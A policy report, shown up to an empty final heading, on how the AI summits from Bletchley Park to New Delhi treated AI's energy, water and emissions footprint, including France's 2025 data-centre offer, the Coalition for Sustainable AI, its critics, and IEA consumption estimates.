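# AI's energy and environmental footprint as an issue at international AI summits

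## What the summit declarations say about energy and the environment

Britain hosted the first in a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government, ministers, AI companies, researchers, international organisations and campaign groups attend the summits. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part at Bletchley Park, while Paris and New Delhi each drew participants from more than 100 countries.

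Each summit ends in a declaration, which is a political statement and, unlike a ratified treaty, creates no legal duties. No parliament votes on it, no court can enforce it, and the summit series has no secretariat to check what the signatories did afterwards. The declarations are still useful evidence of what a particular group of governments would and would not sign, because officials argue over single words.

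Participants at international AI summits argue over, among other things, AI's own use of electricity, water and materials, and how much of the agenda it should take up.

### The footprint and its units

AI's footprint is the electricity, water and materials used to build and run AI systems, and the greenhouse gases emitted in the process. Much of it comes from data centres, buildings full of servers that train and run AI models and other software. The servers use electricity and give off heat, which many data centres remove with water. Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, continues for as long as people use it.

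Companies tend to give the size of new data centres in gigawatts (GW), while researchers estimate consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh), which causes confusion. Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a data centre draws electricity at a given moment, and terawatt-hours measure energy, the amount it draws over time. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

The *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026), produced by the New Delhi summit's Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group, gives 100 megawatts as typical for a large AI data centre. That is roughly the consumption of 100,000 households. The playbook also cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 15 weeks and 42.4 gigawatt-hours, which works out to an average draw of about 17 megawatts.

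### What would make the footprint a central concern

No summit text defines "central concern", so the test below is this report's own. An issue counts as a central concern if the declaration names it as a priority, it has its own working programme, and governments or companies make commitments that outsiders can check. A commitment is checkable if it includes a number, a date or a duty to report.

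This is a high standard for a non-binding process, but safety came close to meeting it in Seoul, where it was one of three named priorities. National AI safety institutes and an international scientific report gave it a programme of work. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the summit, 16 companies had signed safety commitments. Under these, leading developers would publish, before the summit in France, frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, and anyone can check whether a company met that deadline.

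### Bletchley Park and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) does not mention AI's energy or environmental footprint. It mentions clean energy and climate once, in a list of fields where AI could do good, alongside food security and biodiversity. It uses the word "sustainable" only to describe development and growth. The signatories were worried about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Both items on their agenda deal with safety risks. The footprint scores zero on the three-part test, which is unsurprising for a summit on AI safety.

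AI's energy and environmental footprint first entered the summit series at Seoul, which histories that start with the Paris summit miss. The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, which ten countries and the European Union signed, and a longer ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the European Union signed the next day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) reproduces both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*.

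The leaders gave the subject one clause. In a paragraph on policy frameworks they called for "environmentally sustainable development and use of technology and infrastructure" across the life cycle of AI systems. The ministers went further. They encouraged developers and deployers to consider their "potential environmental footprint such as energy and resource consumption", and they encouraged companies to make resource-efficient models, use low-power AI chips and run environmentally friendly data centres. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said in the closing press release that his government would share successful cases of low-power chips to reduce AI's effects on energy and the environment. (It is a remedy that suits a country with a large chip industry.)

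AI's environmental footprint was not a priority in the ministers' statement. They organised the statement under safety, innovation and inclusivity, and the environmental paragraph is the last of four under innovation. In it, they "encourage" companies to act, but they don't plan any proposals or set a date. They went further on severe risks, saying they would work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds beyond which a model's risks become severe, and that they aimed to have proposals ready for the summit in France.

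### The Paris statement

The Paris summit made AI's environmental footprint a named priority. Its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, issued on 11 February 2025, lists six priorities, the fifth of which is "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet". According to the official list, as reproduced on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission affirmed these priorities.

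Under the priorities come three paragraphs on delivery, one of them on energy. It has four steps:

- sharing knowledge to foster investment in sustainable AI systems, meaning hardware, infrastructure and models
- promoting an international discussion on AI and the environment
- welcoming an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency (IEA), the intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics
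- showcasing energy-friendly AI innovation.

Only the observatory is something an outsider could later check for. *AI Action Summit* (2025), a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, gave the observatory's release date as 10 April 2025 and described it as a collection of worldwide data on AI's electricity needs. Such data is useful because governments can hardly negotiate over electricity use that nobody has measured. But the observatory places no obligations on the signatories. They set no target and did not commit to reporting their own data centres' consumption, and the statement does not contain the words "water", "emissions" or "climate". France also launched the voluntary Coalition for Sustainable AI at the summit, but it is separate from the declaration and has its own membership.

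The energy paragraph opens with the signatories' claim that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". Down To Earth repeated this as fact, but it is wrong, at least on the natural reading. The official programme for Seoul, published as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes a ministers' session on "sustainability and resilience" and lists "energy and environmental threats" first among the harms to discuss. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* reported that the ministers did discuss them, along with employment. France took part in Seoul and signed both the Seoul statement and this one.

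The Paris summit differed from Seoul mainly in how prominently it treated energy. The Paris declaration gave energy its own paragraph and its own priority, while in Seoul it was one of several examples in a session that also covered disinformation, bias and jobs. The format was not much of a change, because companies, academics and civil society groups had also sat in on the Seoul session.

Paris passes the first part of the test. It partly passes the second, with an observatory that another organisation runs, and fails the third.

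### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States and the United Kingdom are the most conspicuous absences from the Paris list. Their reasons differed, and only one country's objection had any reported connection with the environment.

Vice President JD Vance made the American case in public, telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He spoke of electricity as something to build more of, since the countries that won at AI would need reliable power plants, and did not present AI's footprint as the obstacle. Press reports at the time gave a more specific explanation, that Washington had opposed the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". No American official gave that reason on the record, so it is weaker evidence than a speech, but it is plausible. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks earlier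 and had begun on its first day to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and close federal diversity programmes.

The United States had not always objected to this language. Under President Biden, it signed the Seoul texts, which had "inclusivity" as one of their three goals and "environmentally sustainable development" among their aims. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the US administration changed far more than the wording of the declarations did.

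The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris declaration but did not sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about the harder questions of national security. It added that it had signed a separate agreement on sustainability in Paris. If that explanation is taken at face value, Britain did not stay out because of the declaration's environmental language. Its record supports this, since it had co-chaired the Seoul summit and signed the paragraph there on energy and resource consumption. Some observers suspected that Britain did not want to break with the United States. That is hard to test, and even if true, it would not show that Britain objected to the environmental language.

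### The New Delhi Declaration

A year later both countries signed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit. The official list of signatories from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 states, including China and Russia, as well as the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), reviewing the summit series for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarize its course as "From Safety to Impact".

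Early press counts are lower because countries kept joining. Dawn reported 86 countries when the text came out. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and said Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit.

India organised the summit around three themes, or Sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven pillars, or Chakras. A working group led by India and co-chaired by France prepared the pillar called "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency". Despite this framing, the footprint is less prominent in the declaration than it was in Paris, with only one sentence before the text turns to affordability. In that sentence, the signatories recognise AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources and "underscore the importance of developing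 energy efficient AI systems".

The first half of that sentence is franker than the Paris statement, in which the signatories never said that AI's demands were growing. The second half is much narrower. Efficiency concerns the energy a system needs for a given amount of work, while sustainability, as ordinarily understood, concerns the total. A data centre can become more efficient every year and still draw more power. The working group notes in its playbook that large AI facilities are often more efficient per unit of computing than older ones but use far more electricity and water overall because of their size. A government can favour efficient AI without accepting that there is any limit to respect, and companies already want efficiency because electricity costs them money.

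The New Delhi Declaration also omits the word "planet", as well as "sustainable" and "inclusive", which Washington had reportedly opposed. The signatories refer to "the three Sutras" without naming them, so the declaration leaves out the theme under which India had placed the environment.

Comparing the declarations can't show whether the changes to the environmental language secured the two signatures, because the drafters changed other things at the same time. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The New Delhi text mentions neither. It refers instead to respect for national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a fairly short document. A government that disliked regulation, global governance or the word "sustainable" would have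 found the New Delhi text easier to sign. Britain had no stated quarrel with the environmental language, so the changes on governance are the more likely explanation for its signature.

### The principles and the playbook

Most of the New Delhi summit's material on AI's footprint is in two documents outside the declaration. Governments recognised the first, a set of voluntary guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, as a guide for their own work. They took note of the second, the playbook, as "a reference resource". In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing its contents.

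IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the principles among the official outcomes. IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from an association of privacy professionals, describes them as focused on energy-efficient AI systems, which matches the declaration.

The playbook is much fuller and more specific than any summit declaration. The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group starts from two obstacles: too little clean and reliable power, and data centres in places without the local resources to support them. It expects fossil fuels to meet much of the added demand in the near term, partly because a company can build a data centre in three years or less, while the power lines that would bring it wind or solar electricity may take a decade. The group reports that 43% of the world's data centres operate in areas of high water stress.

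The working group asks governments to first decide which uses of AI serve national goals, before they commit energy and land to them. It says organisations should settle early how fast and reliable a service has to be, so that they don't buy more computing than they need. Developers should prefer small models built for one task where these are good enough; the group cites UNESCO research in which such models cut energy use by up to 90%. It also asks planners to consider water and clean power when they choose sites, and to plan data centres and the electricity grid together.

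Countries then identify which of four types they belong to. "AI-Energy Accelerators" use demand from AI to speed up investment in clean power and grids. "AI Scalers" get more out of their existing infrastructure. "Clean Power Players" have plenty of low-carbon electricity and can host computing for others. "AI Foundation Builders" start with modest models and services while they build up renewable energy and digital infrastructure. The group calls this guidance "indicative" and says it does not want to prescribe a single approach.

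That is sensible as advice, since Norway and Myanmar face different problems, but it also means that no government can fail to comply. The working group wants to challenge the idea that progress in AI must do substantial harm to the environment, so its document is more likely to include ways to reduce the harm from AI's growth than reasons to limit that growth.

India also launched a "Resilient AI Challenge" with UNESCO and France, according to The Arunachal Times (2026). Together with the working group and its two documents, this gives New Delhi more of a programme than the Paris declaration offered, though the signatories gave the working group no task beyond the summit. But Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the operational details thin, and Dawn reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. Leading AI companies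 also made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit, but according to IAPP these aim to widen access to AI and innovation.

| Text | Signatories on the official list | Named priority | Own programme | Checkable commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | No | No | No |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No, one clause | No | No |
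| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No, one paragraph under innovation | No | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | In part: the IEA observatory | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency | In part: energy efficiency only | In part: working group, principles, playbook | No |

### Plans for Geneva

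The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from August, lists two strategic priorities, neither of which is energy: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Energy was also absent from the aims that the minister Albert Rösti described in Geneva in July. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss want to stress the participation of all countries, including developing ones, and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use.

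The outline for the Geneva summit comes ten months ahead of the event and is not yet an agenda. "Responsible" use could be stretched to cover data centres if enough governments asked for it. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) notes that Rösti's department, which is in charge of the preparations, also handles environment, transport, energy and communications.

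## What France promised in Paris and why critics called it a contradiction

On the evening of 10 February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day of the summit by asking investors to build data centres in France. His main argument was that the country had electricity to spare. The next day, when France issued the Paris statement, his government also launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose founding document warns that AI's footprint could undermine the world's climate goals. Critics thought Macron's pitch contradicted that warning.

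### Macron's offer

Macron began by announcing €109 billion of French and foreign private investment, according to the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He said this was on the same scale as recent American announcements, relative to the size of the French market. His government had found 35 sites for data centres.

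Energy was the most important point for Macron. He said France had low-carbon electricity that it could turn up or down as needed, more than 75% of it from nuclear plants, and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before (he said "terawatt"). Companies could therefore build many data centres, he argued, on top of what French firms and households already needed. He summed this up as "plug, baby, plug", in contrast to the "drill, baby, drill" of a "good friend" across the ocean.

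Macron also told the audience "Let's rush" and promised to speed up permits for data centres. He said his government would handle them the way France had handled the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral. That work was finished a little over five years after the 2019 fire because France set a deadline, cut procedures and put one person in charge.

Macron's export figure is accurate. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage transmission grid, reported net exports of 89 TWh in 2024 and a record 92.3 TWh in 2025 in its *Bilan électrique 2025* (2026). His figure for the nuclear share was too high, since the same data put it at about 67% for 2024. This error barely weakens his argument, because hydropower, wind and solar bring the low-carbon share to about 95%. A bigger weakness is that he did not mention water, materials or AI's footprint, nor the Coalition his government was about to launch.

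Two announcements added specific plans to the speech. Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents out computing power for AI, announced a memorandum of understanding with the French government for a 1 GW supercomputer, with an initial investment of €10 billion (Fluidstack, 2025). Converge Digest reported that the first phase would be running in 2026. The state-owned utility EDF offered companies four of its industrial sites, with about 2 GW of available power in total, and planned to add two more by 2026. According to Data Center Dynamics, EDF said the sites already had grid connections, which would save developers several years.

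### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France started the Coalition with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. Companies, associations and research institutes join as members, while governments and international organisations join as supporters. All endorse a "shared vision", which calls for standard ways to measure AI's environmental impact, life-cycle analysis from mining to electronic waste, and frameworks for companies to disclose their impact.

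The founding document of the Coalition for Sustainable AI places it outside international law. Members make no binding or financial commitments, and they do not endorse the initiatives that the Coalition lists.

Two press releases, both titled *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), give different numbers of founding participants. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's version lists 91 partners and ten countries, while UNEP's lists over 100 partners and eleven countries. Neither explains the difference, but organisations were probably still signing up. Both include the same quotation from the French minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, except for the membership figures, which are "more than 80 members, including 33 companies" in the ministry's version and more than 90 members and 37 companies in UNEP's.

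The chip designers Nvidia and AMD joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, along with IBM, the Chinese search company Baidu, the French AI developer Mistral, and EDF. Data Center Dynamics noted that none of the hyperscale cloud providers (the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest data centres) had joined, nor had OpenAI or Anthropic. Their consumption data would be the most useful. The Coalition's *Members & Supporters* list from mid-2026 still has none of them, although it does include a local Google developers' club. India has joined the supporting governments, but the United States and China have not. Britain has been a supporter from the start, so the Coalition is presumably the separate sustainability agreement that Britain said it had signed in Paris.

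By 2026 the Coalition had about 220 members and 23 supporting countries and international organisations, according to a presentation by the Coalition for Sustainable AI for newcomers. Its output consists mostly of reference material and events:

- an online hub listing 25 initiatives to reduce AI's footprint and 41 that use AI for environmental purposes
- a roadmap for technical standards, first published for the Paris summit and updated for New Delhi
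- the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition to compress AI models so that they use less energy
- a guide to buying sustainable AI for public authorities, planned for the second half of 2026.

A member company, Resilio, is also leading an attempt to measure the life-cycle impact of generative AI on up to 16 indicators by the Geneva summit. For the rest of 2026, the Coalition has scheduled side events at UN meetings in Geneva and a networking breakfast with Mistral in October. The Coalition has a working programme, which the Paris declaration mostly lacked, and common standards would make companies' figures comparable. But no member has promised to consume less, or even to publish its own figures.

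The Paris summit's most concrete product in this area is the observatory that the IEA announced alongside the Coalition. The French ministry gave it three tasks, of which only the first concerns AI's footprint: to forecast the energy needs of data centres and AI models with a transparent method, to use AI to optimise energy systems and cut emissions, and to promote innovation in AI for energy.

### What the critics wrote

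*Within Bounds* (Green Screen Coalition, 2025), the critics' main text, came out on 5 February, before Macron spoke. Five groups, including the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation, published it with over 90 signatories. The count reached 100 by the summit and later passed 130, according to Coding Rights' *Within Bounds*. Signatories included Amnesty International, European Digital Rights, AlgorithmWatch and several Friends of the Earth groups. Inria, the French public institute for computer science, and the research network Climate Change AI were on both sides, since they signed the text and are also founding members of the Coalition.

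The signatories made 15 demands in five groups: phasing out fossil fuels, computing within limits, responsible supply chains, public participation and transparency. Several would be expensive to meet. The signatories wanted governments to place "moratoria or caps on the energy demand of data centres", and schools, hospitals and households to come before AI where electricity is scarce. They called on companies to power new data centres with local renewable energy that would not otherwise have existed, and to end contracts that supply AI for oil and gas exploration. They also wanted each data centre to disclose its water and electricity use.

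Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a think tank critical of the AI industry, presented this view in the plenary keynote at the summit's own sustainability forum on 11 February. Myers West (2025) called sustainable and limitless growth for data centres a myth, and said the boom was harming the water, air and land of communities from Indiana to Chile. She cited research by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels that data centres' electricity demand in Europe could rise by up to 160% by 2030.

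AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, addressed both Macron's speech and the Coalition. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, its executive directors, Müller and Spielkamp, welcomed the fact that AI's sustainability had become an issue in international politics. But they thought many of the announcements framed the goal as building more and bigger AI and easing the rules, without worrying too much about sustainability because "clean" nuclear power would take care of it. They suspected the Coalition of "window-dressing" and declined to take part.

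Critics based the charge of contradiction on claims about efficiency, voluntary pledges and nuclear power. The French side has a better answer to some of these claims than to others.

### Growth and efficiency

The first claim is that growth in computing cancels out gains in efficiency. The Shift Project, a French energy and climate think tank and founding member of the Coalition, reached this conclusion from IEA data in *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2025). Efficiency improved, but the supply of computing power grew so fast that total consumption accelerated anyway. French figures are consistent with this on a small scale. Data centres in France used 4.3 TWh in 2024, 7% more than the year before and 31% more than in 2018, according to *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026) by SDES, the environment ministry's statistics office. The 2024 total was still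 only about 1% of the country's electricity.

France has promoted "frugal AI" with a voluntary standard in 2024 and a competition in which more than 60 teams built energy-efficient models for environmental tasks. These efforts don't answer the critics' claim, which is about AI's total footprint. The Coalition's founders concede much of that claim. They expect the footprint to "increase exponentially" and write that it could exceed planetary boundaries if unchecked. Macron implies that growth in consumption does little harm if the electricity is clean, but that depends on where the electricity would otherwise have gone.

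### Voluntary pledges

The second claim, that voluntary pledges are not binding, is not in dispute, since the Coalition's founders say the same in their own questions and answers. They argue that decision-makers, engineers and investors "first need to share scientific facts, data, standards, and possible solutions". This defence is less convincing because the founders do not name a second step.

France can also point to binding rules outside the summit series. The Sénat (2026), the upper house of the French parliament, listed two in February: a decree that ties a reduced electricity tax for data centres to environmental conditions, and the transposition of the European Union's 2023 energy efficiency directive into French law. The senators wanted the rules to remain stable after that, to reassure investors. These measures could do more than the Coalition to change how French data centres operate,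 but they are not commitments that other countries can sign at an AI summit.

### Water, land, waste and materials

The third claim is that nuclear power leaves questions about water, land, waste and materials unresolved, though the critics' texts support it unevenly. In *Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition and its co-signatories call nuclear energy "largely a dangerous distraction", a phrase Myers West also used. They object that small modular reactors will take a long time to arrive and that restarting closed plants, such as Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, carries safety risks. Neither objection applies to Macron's offer, which relied on reactors that were already running.

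The critics' point about other resources applies even to low-carbon data centres. These still need land, chips and usually some way to get rid of heat, and their servers become waste when operators replace them. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, also wrote in *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (December 2025) that the growth of AI and data centres was putting more pressure on water, rare metals and land.

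*Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026), published by the industry's trade association, France Datacenter, responds to concerns about water by putting data centres at 0.0023% of French water withdrawals in 2023. If that is right, their water use is not a national problem in France today. But a national share doesn't show how a large new site would affect one river in a dry August, and the sites in Macron's plan are far larger than those that existed in 2023. The French government said it chose its sites based on available land, grid capacity and local acceptance, and did not list water among the criteria.

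EDF's offer partly addresses concerns about land use because it includes the grounds of former power stations. The French side has responded to concerns about materials and electronic waste with the Coalition's call for life-cycle analysis, which would measure the problem.

### What one gigawatt would do to emissions

Macron had a good case on electricity supply. Fluidstack's 1 GW site would use 8.76 TWh a year if it ran constantly at full power. That is twice as much as all of France's data centres used in 2024, but only about a tenth of the 90 TWh that Macron said France had exported. France exported 92.3 TWh in 2025, enough to run ten and a half such sites. Annual totals can hide shortages on winter evenings, but RTE found that France was a net exporter almost 99% of the time in 2025.

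The site's emissions are harder to estimate because they depend on whether its electricity use reduces French exports. French power plants emitted 19.6 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that rate, the site's 8.76 TWh a year would produce about 0.17 million tonnes. But if France exported 8.76 TWh less as a result, other countries would have to generate the difference. RTE estimates that French exports avoided 27 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, half of them in Italy and a little over a quarter in Germany and Belgium. That averages 2.6 million tonnes per 8.76 TWh, about fifteen times the first figure.

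The larger figure is an average, and the real effect could be lower. France sometimes has surplus electricity. In 2025, solar and wind operators held back about 3 TWh when prices were negative, and nuclear plants also reduced output around midday in spring and summer. A data centre that used only this surplus would not displace any other use of electricity. But prices were negative for only 513 hours, in which a constant 1 GW load would use about 0.5 TWh.

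It also matters where the company would have built instead. If the alternative was Italy, moving the site to France changes little, because the two countries trade on the same European network and Italian gas plants end up covering much of the demand either way, as long as the cross-border lines have room. If the alternative was the United States, France does better. France Datacenter calls French electricity 18 times more decarbonised than American electricity, which would put the same site in America at roughly 3 million tonnes. Against 2.6 million tonnes of lost savings abroad, that is an advantage of perhaps a sixth, a long way from eighteen to one. (Both numbers are rough averages, so the gap could easily be wider or narrower.)

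*Within Bounds* argues that if data centres take renewable power that others need, the emissions move elsewhere. The argument applies equally to French nuclear exports, although neither the signatories nor Myers West nor AlgorithmWatch applied it to them.

Replacing fossil fuels at home is a competing use for France's surplus electricity. Fossil fuels still supplied 56% of the country's final energy consumption in 2024, mostly for transport, heating and industry, and RTE wants the surplus to help replace them. RTE also welcomes data centres as a new use, but The Shift Project warned in November 2026 that their reservations of grid capacity were starting to compete with industrial decarbonisation projects, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026).

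### How much France has built

Macron repeated his case at a nuclear energy summit in March 2026, and investors kept making promises. At Choose France, the government's annual investment event, Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese group SoftBank, announced 5 GW of data centres costing up to €75 billion, according to Tech Times' *SoftBank Bets Up to €75 Billion on Nuclear-Powered AI Data Centers* (2026). Running at full power all year, they would use 43.8 TWh, nearly half of France's net electricity exports. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reported that officials and investors were already warning of delays from grid limits and permits.

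Some of the projects have progressed. In January 2026 the government had 63 suitable sites, up from 35, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the Ministère chargé de l’Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). Companies were seeking 28.6 GW in total and had both a site and a connection commitment for 5.8 GW. EDF had entered exclusive talks with the developer OpCore over its site at Montereau, south-east of Paris. By June EDF had also chosen SoftBank for a 400 MW data centre at Bouchain in the north and the French developer Eclairion for 330 MW at Loire-sur-Rhône, according to BeBeez's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026).

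Despite the sites and commitments, hardly any of the promised capacity was drawing power in 2025, the year of Macron's speech. All the data centres on RTE's transmission grid together used nearly 1 TWh that year, up from 0.8 TWh in 2024. That is an average of about 0.11 GW.

Reservations have grown much faster. Data centres had reserved 5 GW of grid capacity at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Shift Project figures in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). Using all of that capacity year-round would take twice as much electricity as France exports, but this almost certainly won't happen. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites RTE figures for eight data centres that had joined the transmission grid since 2016, which had contracted for 800 MW but were drawing only 120 MW. At that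 rate, 21 GW of reservations would lead to about 3 GW of use, or some 28 TWh a year, though AI sites may well run closer to capacity than older ones.

Unused reservations hold up the queue for grid connections. In the most congested parts of the Paris region, data centres wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get the permits and build the site, according to *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026). The region's planning agency blames phantom projects for part of the delay. Macron was right about generation when he said, "Electricity is available, you can plug, it's ready," but connecting to the grid can take years. The wait is shorter, at three to four years, for the government's five fast-track sites, which have more than 700 megawatts of potential power.

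The French industry's own forecast is much lower than the announcements. France Datacenter expects installed capacity to reach about 2.3 GW by 2030, up from 714 MW in 2024. It expects 35 to 40% of the 2030 total, or 0.8 to 0.9 GW, to be for AI, which is less than the single site that Fluidstack announced in Paris.

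## How large AI's energy and water footprint is

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of global consumption, and AI probably accounted for a little over a third of that. A simple question to a chatbot uses about a third of a watt-hour, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for two minutes. These figures are compatible, although the first makes AI's footprint look large and the second makes it look trivial. Energy analysts estimate the total by modelling the whole sector, while companies publish per-question figures for their own products. Independent researchers also run AI models on their own hardware and measure the electricity used.

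### What data centres use worldwide

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so the IEA, whose observatory France announced in Paris, models their electricity use by estimating how many servers are running, how much power they draw and how much electricity goes on cooling. Its latest full study is Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026. Those who commented on drafts included staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher who has long criticised companies for disclosing too little. They did not endorse the results, but the companies and Luccioni had reasons to look for errors in opposite directions.

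The IEA found that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and sites built mainly for AI used 50% more. Global electricity use grew by 3%, to 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres therefore accounted for about 70 TWh of the roughly 830 TWh increase, or a twelfth. Their share of total use rose from its 2024 level of about 1.5%, as reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

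In April the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects slightly more, roughly 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) says the newer figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' existing and announced policies. The difference between the two projections is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

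The IEA's outlook to 2030 has barely changed since the agency's first report in 2025, despite the boom in investment. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) attributes this to shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. The agency thinks these shortages make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but that consumption could exceed its projection after 2030 if suppliers catch up.

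AI's share of the 485 TWh has to be inferred. InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report on the November outlook, attributes three quarters of the growth to 2030 to AI. That would be about 350 TWh, more electricity than Britain uses in a year. The IEA also expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple over the period. If tripling adds 350 TWh, those sites used about 175 TWh in 2025, or 36% of the total. The estimate is rough because it combines two editions of the IEA's figures and because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

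The IEA's model cannot show how much electricity goes to training and how much to inference, or what any one company uses. The agency asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure.

### Why consumption rises while each task gets cheaper

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, which calls this faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. Total consumption also depends on how many tasks people run and how demanding those tasks are.

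Major AI providers reported about three times as many active users as a year earlier. If those users had done the same things as before, at a tenth of the energy per task, AI's energy consumption would have fallen by 70%. Instead, consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%, which implies about five times as much computing per user as the year before.

Part of that was training, which users never see. The IEA emphasises new uses: generating video, "reasoning" models that write long intermediate steps before answering, and agents that carry out tasks on their own. These can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Kauf infers from the scale of investment that such uses must grow very fast, because plain text could never use all the capacity of the data centres that companies are building. This inference depends on investors having judged demand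 correctly, and the IEA accepts that growth would slow if they lost confidence.

### Emissions

The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, or 2% of the power sector's total. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. The November outlook projects a 70% rise by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Since electricity use doubles over the same period, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth.

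The averages combine regions with very different sources of electricity. According to Kitson, the agency expects that in 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union.

These estimates leave out the emissions from making the servers. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) adds them to growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey, and finds that they are considerable. A shorter version, *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, estimates that in the worst case, manufacturing emissions would be of the same order of magnitude as those from running the servers, and AI data centres could use up the entire global CO2 budget for 2040. The worst case assumes the expansion that the AI industry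 promotes, which Vanderbauwhede regards as hype and which the shortages make harder to achieve. Even with slower growth, the IEA's totals understate AI's contribution because they leave out manufacturing.

### How a small share strains a local grid

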